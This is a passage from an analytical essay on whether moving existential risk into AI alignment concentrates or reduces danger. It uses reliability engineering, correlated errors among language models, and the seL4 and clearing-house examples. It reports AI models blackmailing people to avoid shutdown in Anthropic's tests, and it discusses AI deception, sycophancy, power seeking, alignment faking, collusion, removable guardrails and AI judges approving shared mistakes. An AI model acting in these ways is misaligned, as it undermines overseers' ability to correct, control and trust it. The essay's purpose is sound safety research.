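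Settling space would help mainly against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of total existential risk by Ord's estimates. Thorstad doubts that a superintelligence that could take control of the Earth would fail to deal with a few colonists on Mars. Colonies around distant stars might be safer, but they are many millennia away.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI will end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. The argument for concentration relies on this possibility, which Thorstad's objections to the other routes leave open. The research organisation Rethink Priorities examines the possibility directly, listing 18 premises that a strong version of the argument might need. These include that aligned AI could solve the other risks and keep them solved, and that the long future would be good. Because every premise is open to dispute, Rethink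 Priorities thinks a low probability is reasonable for the argument as a whole, perhaps below 1 per cent.

That probability applies to a much stronger claim than that existential risk will fall. Rethink Priorities is testing the view that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly more valuable than other good causes, so some premises concern moral theory or animal welfare. It also says that the premises do not form a logical argument and that some may be unnecessary. The chance that AI reduces existential risk could be far higher than 1 per cent. Shulman, whom Rethink Priorities quotes, puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50 per cent.

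It is also strange to expect the risk to stay constant. At 20 per cent a century, humanity would have about a one in nine chance of lasting ten centuries and a one in five billion chance of lasting a hundred. People have made flying and other dangerous activities much safer, but they did so partly by studying accidents, and nobody would be able to study human extinction after it happened.

A small chance that the danger ends can account for most of the expected value of reducing risk. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the perilous period lasts two centuries and that the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent, Thorstad's figure of 160 centuries adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value of a one-tenth cut in risk. The constant-risk model adds only 0.1. People disagree about whether such unlikely possibilities should decide how much money goes to existential risk. How to divide that money between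 alignment and other dangers depends more on whether AI would end the perilous period. If it would, alignment work can reduce the risk in every later century, while a stockpile of masks may protect people only until the masks wear out.

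## Whether AI trustworthiness is one problem

In the exponential example, merging the other risks into AI alignment saved almost nothing once the merged problem took ten times as much work as one of the original risks. A government that relies on an AI adviser needs several things to go right, although people speak of "the alignment problem" as if it were a single problem.

### What reliance requires

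Suppose ministers are relying on the adviser to get the country through a pandemic. Five conditions have to hold:

- The adviser has the right aims. It is trying to contain the outbreak, and not just to give advice that ministers will like.
- It is competent in the domain, which here means virology, hospital statistics and vaccine supply.
- It is honest about its limits, so ministers know when an estimate of the death rate is a guess.
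- It is secure against tampering. Nobody has altered the model or planted false instructions in the hospital data it reads.
- The operator uses it well. Ministers ask about the right dangers, act on the answers and don't turn the system against their own citizens.

A good result requires the four parts of trustworthiness and a fifth condition, good use, which depends on the people in charge. If each condition has a 95 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Because one failure is enough to spoil the result, the single problem has the same structure as the many risks it replaced.

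That doesn't make *a* 23 per cent, since most failures would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Some conditions can also make up for others. An adviser that knows little about a new virus does limited harm if it admits this and ministers call in virologists who still work for the government.

The conditions also differ in how much meeting them for one danger helps with the others. Correcting the adviser's aims or keeping hackers out helps with every danger at once. Competence carries over less easily, because an AI that reads radar signals perfectly may still misjudge a pathogen. A society that relies on an AI to manage ten dangers may therefore have one problem of aims, one of security and up to ten of competence.

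Even getting the aims and the honesty right involves many separate tasks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten kinds of failure, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty. The agents chose different remedies for different failures. Nearly all their methods for reducing sycophancy (98 per cent) trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, while 95 per cent of those for power seeking used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. Fixing one failure can make another worse, so in a later experiment the researchers had an agent address all ten at once and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

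A defender of the single-problem view can point out that the agents made progress on all ten failures with the same research procedure. For each one, they read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model, scored it and tried again. On this evidence, alignment looks like a field of many problems, the kind in which Cotton-Barratt expects steady returns.

Security is another distinct problem. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* argues that companies are doing badly at preventing the theft of weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, but that success requires no new fundamental science, unlike alignment. If that is right, part of the merged problem needs guards, engineers and money, and a breakthrough in alignment would not help with it.

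### Which target the argument needs

How hard it is to align an AI depends on what it should be aligned with. An AI aligned with a user's task does that task the way the user wants. An AI aligned with human values also considers what matters to everyone else, and one aligned with idealised values pursues what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

Alignment with tasks is the easiest to train and sell. A developer can ask people which of two draft emails they prefer, and customers will pay for the better one. Nobody can collect thousands of rated examples of a just society, and people disagree about what one would look like. OpenAI, which has experimented with training beneficial traits into its models, treats the choice of values as a question for society. Alignment with idealised values is harder still, because decision-makers would have to accept conclusions they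 now think are wrong. An AI able to persuade them might also be able to deceive them, and they could have trouble telling which it was doing.

An AI adviser aligned only with its users' tasks could still remove a good deal of risk. It could spot an outbreak or identify a false radar alarm without any view on ethics, as long as ministers wanted it to. But much depends on the operator, because alignment also helps one who means harm, such as a ruler who wants to use obedient AI to seize power. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) calls this the bad principal problem.

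To remove that danger as well, the AI would have to refuse some orders. It could do so without settling every moral question, because people with very different values can agree that an AI should not help anyone release a plague or overthrow an elected government. The argument for concentration therefore requires at least that the AI be aligned with users' tasks, within a few limits drawn from widely shared values. Alignment with idealised values is necessary only if the AI will make irreversible decisions, such as how to divide up the resources of space. If it made a mistake in such a decision, humanity could permanently lose much of its potential even if everyone survived.

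Someone defending the argument can easily switch between two meanings of "aligned". The claim that aligned AI would remove most of the other risks is most convincing if "aligned" means that the AI has excellent values and acts on them, while the claim that alignment is one tractable problem is most convincing if it means only that the AI does what its user asks. Anyone who relies on both claims has to use the same meaning in each.

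### One system or a world of them

Suppose every government had an AI adviser that did exactly what its ministers wanted. One adviser notices that a neighbouring country has raised its missile alert and recommends doing the same. The neighbour's adviser sees this and recommends going a level higher. Neither AI has misunderstood or misled its ministers, but the two countries are closer to war.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thinks alignment research pays too little attention to cases like this. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), he distinguishes alignment from AI existential safety, which means preventing AI technology from posing risks as bad as human extinction. Most alignment work concerns one system and one person, but existential safety depends on interactions among many systems and people. Critch thinks existential failure is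 most likely to come from problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

*The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, a blog post that draws on an interview with Critch, explains the point with pollution. Nobody wants everyone else to pollute the air, but people still drive to work because each driver gets the benefit while everybody shares the harm. Individually aligned AI systems could do similar damage faster. It is also unclear what "aligned" would mean for a whole society if AI made some people rich and others poor. For this reason, Critch and David Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020) instead discusses delegation and whether people can understand, instruct and control the systems they delegate tasks to.

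Critch argues that success in aligning single systems will make the wider problem urgent. A company can't sell a powerful AI that nobody can direct, so a method for directing it will bring it to market. Other people will then want to share control of the system or build their own. Like Nielsen, Critch expects companies to pay for the kind of alignment their customers want, but they have much less reason to solve problems that arise between those customers. In 2020, Critch therefore gave research on learning a user's preferences only 1 out of 10 for helpfulness to existential safety, and gave 8 to research on holding AI systems and their makers accountable. Critch called these scores entirely subjective.

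The number of times AI is used also matters. Critch calculates that people need to be about 99.99994 per cent sure that each of a million AI operations will avoid some disaster to be even 55 per cent sure that all of them will. The requirement is less strict if the operations are very similar, because a million copies of a model without the relevant flaw could all be safe for the same reason.

Alignment research still matters. Critch and Krueger call alignment the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI safely into society. Two governments that can't control their own AI advisers are unlikely to be able to use them to negotiate a truce. But if the advisers are trustworthy and the governments still end up at war, the catastrophe counts among the other risks. Critch's objection therefore raises *r* and leaves *a* unchanged.

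### Best shot or weakest link

With many developers, it matters whether one success is enough or all of them have to succeed. Economists study the same question for public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared different ways in which individual contributions combine. If developers put in efforts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the two extreme cases are

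best shot: safety depends on the largest of *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ

weakest link: safety depends on the smallest of *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates best-shot and weakest-link problems with the defence of a city. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, one good builder can protect everybody. If it has one wall of uneven height, safety depends on the lowest point, and adding to the highest stretch achieves nothing. For AI, a best-shot problem would justify giving most of the money to the most promising research team. If the problem is weakest-link, the same money might do more good if it went to the least careful developer.

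According to Hirshleifer, people neglect best-shot goods more than weakest-link goods. Everyone can wait for somebody else to provide a best-shot good, but a weakest-link good needs each person's effort, so nobody can count on others to make up for a lapse. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, confirmed in experiments that people free-ride least in weakest-link cases and most in best-shot cases.

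This is reassuring only if the contributors are similar. In Varian's model, the participant who gains least from reliability, relative to the burden of effort, determines how reliable the whole system is. If participants differ, adding more of them makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because the newcomers may include someone with even less reason to take care. AI developers differ widely, from companies with large safety teams to individuals who modify open models at home.

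The case for treating alignment as a best-shot problem is that a training method is information, which anyone can copy. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that advances in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification, might spread this way. Chen and colleagues provide some evidence that methods transfer between models, since the best ones their agents found on small models also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

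However, developers may not share what they find. Blomquist and colleagues note that companies pay for safety research while others benefit, and that many safety advances also make AI more capable. A technique for seeing how a model reasons could help inspectors, but it could also help a rival army build a better model. A government might keep such a technique secret even though releasing it would make other countries' AI safer.

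AI safety may be only as strong as its weakest link, because a developer can ignore a published method. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one careless AI company could devastate the whole industry, and that competition gives companies a strong incentive to cut corners, so they will take much less care than they should. Good intentions may not be enough. If several well-meaning companies each judge whether a system is safe to release, the most optimistic one releases it first, and the more companies there are, the more likely it is that one of them is badly mistaken.

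Openly released models add many more potential weak links. Nielsen warned that their guardrails are easy to remove, and CFG's *Beyond the binary* points out that nobody can contain them after release. The methods used to improve a model's behaviour can also make it worse. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude that is just as intelligent as the original.

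Discovering how to align AI is mostly a best-shot problem, because one developer's success can be enough, but getting everyone to use the discovery is a weakest-link problem, because a single holdout could cause a disaster. Which matters more depends on the purpose. A government that wants a trustworthy AI adviser needs its own supplier to succeed, and other suppliers' failures may not affect that. Humanity's survival requires that no other AI be both dangerous enough and free enough to destroy it. An extra developer raises both the chance that someone finds a solution and the chance that someone causes a disaster.

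The usual reply is that the first aligned system could protect people against later ones. It might find security holes before hostile AI does, test other companies' models, or produce evidence that persuades governments to stop a dangerous project. Its developer could also show that safe AI is commercially viable, leaving competitors no excuse for neglecting safety. In that case, one good system would be enough, and alignment would be a best-shot problem after all.

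Whether the reply works depends largely on how hard defence is compared with attack. A three-month lead would be plenty of time to patch software, but it might be useless against a misaligned AI that designed a new pathogen, since people would still have to make and distribute a vaccine. To prevent dangers like that, the first system would probably have to control who can train or run powerful AI, which again requires a very good treaty or a very powerful enforcer. The reply is therefore fairly convincing for AI of moderate ability, but for superintelligence it requires a protector so powerful that its own trustworthiness would matter even more.

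### Whether a solution lasts

Relocating existential risk into AI alignment is most attractive if people have to make AI trustworthy only once. If they have to do so again for every new generation of models, they face a series of step risks, and the total risk grows for as long as developers keep releasing more powerful systems.

Good behaviour doesn't automatically pass from one model to the next. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) reports that companies that adapt a model to their industry often have to retrain when its developer releases a new version, and that some things that used to work stop working. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight model releases and found that updates brought both improvements and regressions in safety.

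A developer can still reuse the method that produced the good behaviour. Leike reports that, in Anthropic's tests, some fairly simple additions to Claude's training almost eliminated a kind of misbehaviour that included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. He says this had held for later models up to January 2026. If such methods keep working, developers will have to do more training for each new generation but won't have to discover a new method, which is much less work.

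AI may also be able to do this work for its successors. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the unfinished model scored 65 per cent on alignment, against 72 per cent for the fully trained version that Anthropic released. The best attempt used only about 2,400 examples. This is encouraging, but the stronger model was only slightly more capable, at 158 on a general index against 156, and had already received some alignment training. Doing the same for a vastly more capable system could be much harder.

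Chen and colleagues describe other limits. Their agents need a test to improve against, and nobody has written tests for failures that have not appeared yet. Some failures may show up only when an AI works for days on end. Each experiment on those failures would take days instead of half an hour, and alignment could improve more slowly than capability. The researchers also did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

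Leike expects a deeper difficulty once models do work that people can't follow. People can still read and understand what today's models write, which lets them make training data, examine failures and measure progress. Many of these methods will no longer work in the same way when that understanding is lost. The required standard also rises with the stakes, since a 1 per cent chance of error may be tolerable in a system that drafts ministers' letters but not in one that controls missiles. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have so far been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

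Leike responds that people don't have to align superintelligence themselves. They need to build one AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Since this AI would be no more capable than human researchers, they could still check its work, and it could then take over the harder job of aligning its successors. If this worked, the problem would be much more unified, because people would have to get one handover right and the AI would deal with later generations. Every later system would also depend on how well people had judged the first AI.

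The people who write the rules for today's models could also shape far more capable ones, according to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, and rules that carry over may suit the later systems badly. For example, a rule that an assistant should always defer to its user might be harmless in a system that answers short questions but dangerous in one that runs a ministry for months. By then, people may be too used to the rule to notice that someone chose it.

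## What fails together when safeguards depend on the same AI

A badly chosen rule of that kind would affect the adviser's work on pandemics, missiles and biotechnology at once. How much that matters depends on whether the things that go wrong together are dangers or safeguards.

Suppose two dangers each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, and two safeguards each have a 10 per cent chance of failing. Either danger is enough to cause a disaster, but a disaster gets past the safeguards only if both fail.

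| How the two events are related | At least one danger strikes | Both safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 20% | 0% |
| They are independent | 19% | 1% |
| They always happen together | 10% | 10% |

Each row adds up to 20 per cent because the chance that at least one of two events happens is the sum of their chances minus the chance that both happen. Overlap therefore raises the chance that both safeguards fail by as many percentage points as it lowers the risk from the dangers.

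The size of a danger depends on the safeguards against it. If every safeguard against a pandemic relies on the same AI, the risk of a pandemic may grow. People who welcome moving existential risk into AI alignment usually think about the dangers and not the safeguards. Overlap between dangers lowers the total risk if the size of each one is fixed, as with the ten risks of 2 per cent, but shared safeguards can change those sizes.

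### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide humanity's defences into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from happening, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive a global catastrophe to rebuild. Against an engineered virus, the layers might be DNA screening, quarantine and isolated communities with stored food. A danger has to get through all three to cause extinction, so

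chance of extinction = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that the danger gets past prevention, *g* the chance that it then gets past response, and *e* the chance that it then gets past resilience.

Halving any one of these numbers halves the chance of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask which one they can halve the most times. For a large asteroid, response is nearly hopeless because the impact affects the whole world at once, so the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food. The cheap improvements to any one layer soon run out, so where all three layers have a decent chance of working, a large enough budget should cover all of them, a strategy engineers call defence in depth.

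An AI adviser could help with every layer. Suppose, with invented figures, that a virus has a 20 per cent chance of getting past prevention, then a 20 per cent chance of getting past response, then a 10 per cent chance of getting past resilience. The chance of extinction is therefore 0.4 per cent. A sound AI halves all three numbers, which cuts the chance of extinction to 0.05 per cent. A flawed AI raises the original numbers to 50, 80 and 50 per cent, because the government has dismissed the people who used to do the work, and the chance of extinction becomes 20 per cent.

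The government does not know which kind of AI it has. The next table gives the chance of extinction for different degrees of doubt and different numbers of layers that the AI advises on.

| Chance that the AI is flawed | No AI | Prevention only | Prevention and response | All three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.40% | 0.24% | 0.30% | 1.05% |
| 1% | 0.40% | 0.21% | 0.14% | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | 0.40% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0.07% |

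If the AI has a 5 per cent chance of being flawed, using it only for prevention makes people safer, but using it in all three layers more than doubles the risk. Using it in all three beats having no AI only if the chance of a flaw is below about 1.8 per cent, and is the best choice only if that chance is much lower still. A society with more doubts about its AI should therefore keep more of its defences separate from it.

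The formula still holds when one AI advises on every layer, because *g* and *e* are the chances of failure after the earlier layers have already failed. But an early failure is now evidence that the later layers are more likely to fail. If the chance of a flaw in the AI is initially 5 per cent, a catastrophe that gets past prevention raises that chance to 21 per cent, and one that also gets past response raises it to 68 per cent. Officials who tested each layer separately would miss this. They would find average failure rates of 12, 13.5 and 7.25 per cent, multiply them, and conclude that the AI had cut the chance of extinction to 0.12 per cent, when it was really 1.05 per cent.

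Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not considered how the layers of defence interact. They do discuss risk factors, which weaken several defences without directly threatening extinction, and give an example from aviation. In aviation's deadliest accident, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had sent extra traffic there, and the congestion ruled out the usual separate routes for taxiing and take-off. The attack had weakened a safeguard at an airport that was not its target, and an undetected flaw in a widely used AI could similarly weaken many safeguards.

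### Putting a number on the shared cause

Reliability engineers have a simple way to estimate how much a shared cause matters, known as the beta-factor model. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that a component fails either on its own or from a common cause that brings down every component in the group. The share of failures due to the common cause is β, and the rest, which the safety-engineering firm exida writes as 1 − β, are independent. If *n* safeguards each fail with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is roughly

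β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ

Suppose a government has three safeguards against mistaking a radar fault for an attack, and each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, all three safeguards fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. If a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause, that cause alone makes all three fail together 2 per cent of the time. The remaining failures are independent and coincide another 0.08³, or 0.05 per cent, of the time, for a total of 2.05 per cent. A government that assumed independence would underestimate the risk about twentyfold, although each safeguard is as reliable as before. Even if only a hundredth of the failures were shared, the risk would double from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent.

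A fourth safeguard that relied on the same AI would barely help, because the shared 2 per cent risk would remain. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* makes the general point that no number of backups can bring the risk below that of the common cause.

People who favour concentration can find some support in the same arithmetic. Halving the shared part of the failures, so that β falls to a tenth, would cut the risk from 2.05 to about 1.1 per cent, while removing every independent failure would cut it only to 2 per cent. Once all three safeguards depend on one AI, the most useful thing anyone can do is make that AI more trustworthy. But a government that hasn't yet made its safeguards depend on one AI can keep the risk at 0.1 per cent by keeping them independent.

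The model is crude because a real flaw might disable two safeguards but not the third. It also needs a value for β, which nobody has for AI advisers. Engineers normally estimate β from operating records, but there was too little data of that kind for software, so Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) had to adapt the method in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*. Tests can't simply establish that β is close to zero, either. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that at the very low failure rates such systems need, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. A joint failure that happens once in ten million cases is unlikely to turn up in a million tests.

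### Shared weaknesses in alignment methods

Developers could also apply defence in depth to alignment itself, by training one AI with several methods in the hope that some will work if others fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, prefer this to the older idea of looking for a single solution to alignment. They point out that ten techniques that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if they always fail together.

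Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including sudden jumps in AI ability, AIs that pretend to be aligned during training, and AIs that collude with one another. Three techniques that are cheap to use shared almost all their weaknesses: reinforcement learning from human feedback, a version that uses an AI's judgements in place of people's, and training a stronger model with a weaker supervisor. All three rely on the same basic training process and on the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one.

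Other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and alters them. In Dung and Mai's analysis, only one of the seven conditions would clearly make both fail, namely that good behaviour learned in training may change dangerously in new situations. As of 2025, they knew of no highly capable system trained with debate. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on reasoning about the methods, not on measurements of how often they fail together. Still, it suggests that a developer could add several more safety methods and gain very little.

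### Whether several AIs would be independent

A government worried about a shared flaw could buy AI advisers from different developers, using one for pandemics, another for missiles and a third to check the other two. Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared flaws in a similar way with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer.

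In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and then all of them ran on the same million cases.

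Of the 27 programs, 23 gave the right result more than 99.9 per cent of the time, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same geometry mistake, forgetting that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at both universities made such shared mistakes, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of them. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

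Knight and Leveson concluded that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of the method's supporters objected to the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), with AI agents in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On the million cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Even among programs from different agents, 87 of the 158 pairs in which both programs had some failures failed on exactly the same cases. Many programs drew the circle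 through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still helped a good deal. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, and taking the majority answer cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. Voting removed the unusual mistakes, but when two of the three programs shared a mistake, they outvoted the one that was right. For ordinary uses of AI, cutting failures by two thirds is well worth the cost of two extra programs, but it is less reassuring if the remaining mistakes are the ones that could end in catastrophe.

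### How alike language models are

Language models often make the same mistakes when answering questions, even though reasoning about the world in general might allow more variety than programming, where there is one right answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models and about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Across 349 models and about 12,000 questions, most with more options, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

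Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a more careful measure. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance, so raw agreement makes good models look more alike than they are. Goel and colleagues corrected for this:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

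A score of zero means two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would. The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. If a government uses one AI to check another's advice, the checker may therefore approve mistakes because it would have made the same ones.

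Better models can be safer in combination even if their errors are more correlated. Suppose two models' error rates each fall from 20 to 5 per cent, while the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Both are then wrong 3 per cent of the time instead of 8. Someone who assumed their errors were independent would expect 0.25 per cent, underestimating the risk by a factor of twelve, compared with a factor of two for the weaker models. Officials could therefore easily overestimate the safety gain.

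Research from late 2026 suggests that adding more models soon stops helping. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates, and found that the errors of different small models had a correlation of 0.59. If *N* estimates have correlation ρ, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

*N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

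Thirty models are then equivalent to about 1.65 independent models, and a million would be equivalent to only 1.7. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than the rest, contrary to what Kim and colleagues found. These models were small, and stronger ones may behave differently, but the 2025 results give little reason to expect them to be more varied.

Law provides another example. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote did not always select the right answer when a model had given it.

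A government could treat disagreement between AI models as a warning instead of going with the majority. Knight and Leveson describe two early systems that worked this way. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps, and the system disconnected if their results differed by too much, since the crew had backup procedures. On Swedish railways, disagreement turned the signals red. This works well when there is a safe fallback, and ministers can usually wait a day while virologists look at a disputed forecast. But if models disagree about whether a missile attack is under way, neither waiting nor retaliating is obviously safe. Comparing models also can't reveal a mistake that all of them make, because their answers would agree.

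Brand names are a poor guide to which models will fail together. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), mixing models from several companies made failures less correlated, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the failures were independent. Companies train on overlapping public text, often build on the same base models, and measure success with the same tests. The paper recommends measuring the correlation directly and repeating the measurement whenever a developer updates a model.

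Safeguards that use no AI are more likely to be independent. An officer reading raw radar data or a warehouse manager in charge of a mask stockpile can make mistakes, but not because of a language model's blind spot. The officer's check is independent only if the officer reaches a conclusion before seeing the AI's. If the officer sees the AI's reading first and usually agrees with it, the two safeguards together provide little more protection than one.

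### A kernel small enough to prove correct

People who favour concentration can reply that other fields put risk in one place on purpose, because a single place is easier to guard. In computer security, for example, an operating system's kernel runs with full access to the machine, so a bug in it can compromise the whole machine. Giving more code that access would create more places for such bugs. Designers of microkernels therefore move as much code as they can out of the kernel and guard the little that remains.

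The paper *seL4* describes a microkernel of about 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of lower-level code. Its developers proved mathematically that the C code always meets a precise specification. The paper shows why testing is not enough with a small program that divides *x* by *y* if *x* is smaller than *y*, and otherwise divides *y* by *x*. Two tests, with 4 and 2 and then with 8 and 16, run every line without an error. But if *x* is 0 and *y* is −1, the program tries to divide by zero. A tester could find that case in a short program, but a proof covers every such case even in a long program, where nobody can be sure of finding them all by testing.

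The proof took a lot of work even for so small a program. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, counted 7,500 lines of verified code and 200,000 lines of proof, and estimated that the whole project took about 25 person-years. The developers designed the kernel to make the proof easier, running device drivers as ordinary programs outside it, and at first verified only a single-processor version.

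*seL4* states that "a microkernel makes the trustworthiness problem more tractable", which is close to what defenders of concentration hope for from AI. But this gain depends on the microkernel being small and doing very little. Moving risk onto an AI adviser gives the trusted part more and more to do, from reading sewage samples to judging treaties.

Modern AI also lacks a specification, which the seL4 proof needed. The developers of seL4 could write down exactly what each operation should do, but nobody can define mathematically what counts as good advice about an unknown virus. Dung and Mai note that even with a specification, it is hard to prove anything about the safety of a neural network, the kind of statistical model behind today's AI. Making proofs easier to produce would help with that difficulty but would not supply the missing specification.

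A verified kernel could still make it harder to tamper with the computer that runs the adviser, and a small verified program could block any command from the adviser to the missile system. These measures would help with security, one of the four parts of trustworthiness, and would limit what a flawed AI could do directly, but they would not stop ministers from following its bad advice.

Even seL4's guarantee depends on assumptions. The original proof assumed that the compiler, hardware and start-up code were correct. According to the seL4 project, the proofs now cover the binary code that the machine runs. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists work on versions for several processors, on information leaks through timing and on hardware behaviour. An attacker would look for a false assumption, but the developers have at least listed the assumptions they make.

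### Clearing houses and their reserves

Clearing houses in finance are a second case, in which the trusted part is large and sometimes fails. Each side of a trade deals with the clearing house instead of the other side, and still gets its money if the other side goes bankrupt. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments decided that more trades should go through clearing houses. *Clearing risks in OTC derivatives markets* (2018), published by the BIS, the organisation that serves the world's central banks, reports that the share of privately negotiated interest-rate contracts cleared this way rose from about a fifth in 2009 to almost two thirds.

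Clearing houses expect some members to fail, and they have rules about who pays. A clearing house first uses the failed member's margin, which is its deposit against losses, and then that member's contribution to a shared fund. Next, it usually spends some of its own capital before using the other members' contributions. If losses remain, it can demand more from the surviving members.

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, a London clearing house had to unwind 66,390 of the bank's trades, with a face value of $9 trillion. It used about a third of the margin Lehman had posted, and no other member lost anything.

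A much smaller failure in September 2018 went worse. Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader, had bet through Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. According to Nasdaq Clearing's *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018), the gap between them widened by €5.56 on 10 September. The largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60, and the clearing house had set its margins to cover a change of about €4. Aas could not pay the extra margin Nasdaq demanded. Nasdaq invited four of its 166 members to bid for his position, and the sale left a loss of €114 million beyond the margin. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this, and the members' shared fund of €166 million covered the other €107 million. Energy firms and others that had no part in the bet had to refill the fund or face default themselves, according to Gulf Times' *Nasdaq restores Nordic clearing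 buffer after power*.

The shared fund covered the loss, and the market kept operating. But a portfolio that accounted for less than 5 per cent of the margin had used up about two thirds of the fund. BIS explains that Nasdaq had given Aas a 50 per cent discount on part of the margin, assuming that the two prices would continue to move together. Nasdaq had also charged nothing extra for a position so large that it would be hard to sell. The Swedish regulator, Finansinspektionen, found serious deficiencies, including an incorrect calculation that had made margin requirements too low (*Nasdaq Clearing receives warning and administrative fine of MSEK 300*, 2021).

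BIS thinks clearing houses have made the financial system safer overall, but says they can also spread trouble. When prices swing sharply, a clearing house demands more margin from many banks on the same day. The banks may have to sell assets quickly to pay, which makes prices swing further and leads to new demands. A clearing house, which protects banks from one another's failures, can therefore put them all in difficulty at once. Clearing is still very concentrated. BIS's *The concentration of clearing as a challenge* (2025) reports that two clearing houses, in London and Chicago, dominate the trade in interest-rate contracts in emerging-market currencies.

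### Which of these conditions AI meets

The microkernel works because it is small and its developers can inspect every line. Clearing houses are much larger, but they hold reserves, regulators can check their calculations, and everyone knows the rules for handling a failure in advance.

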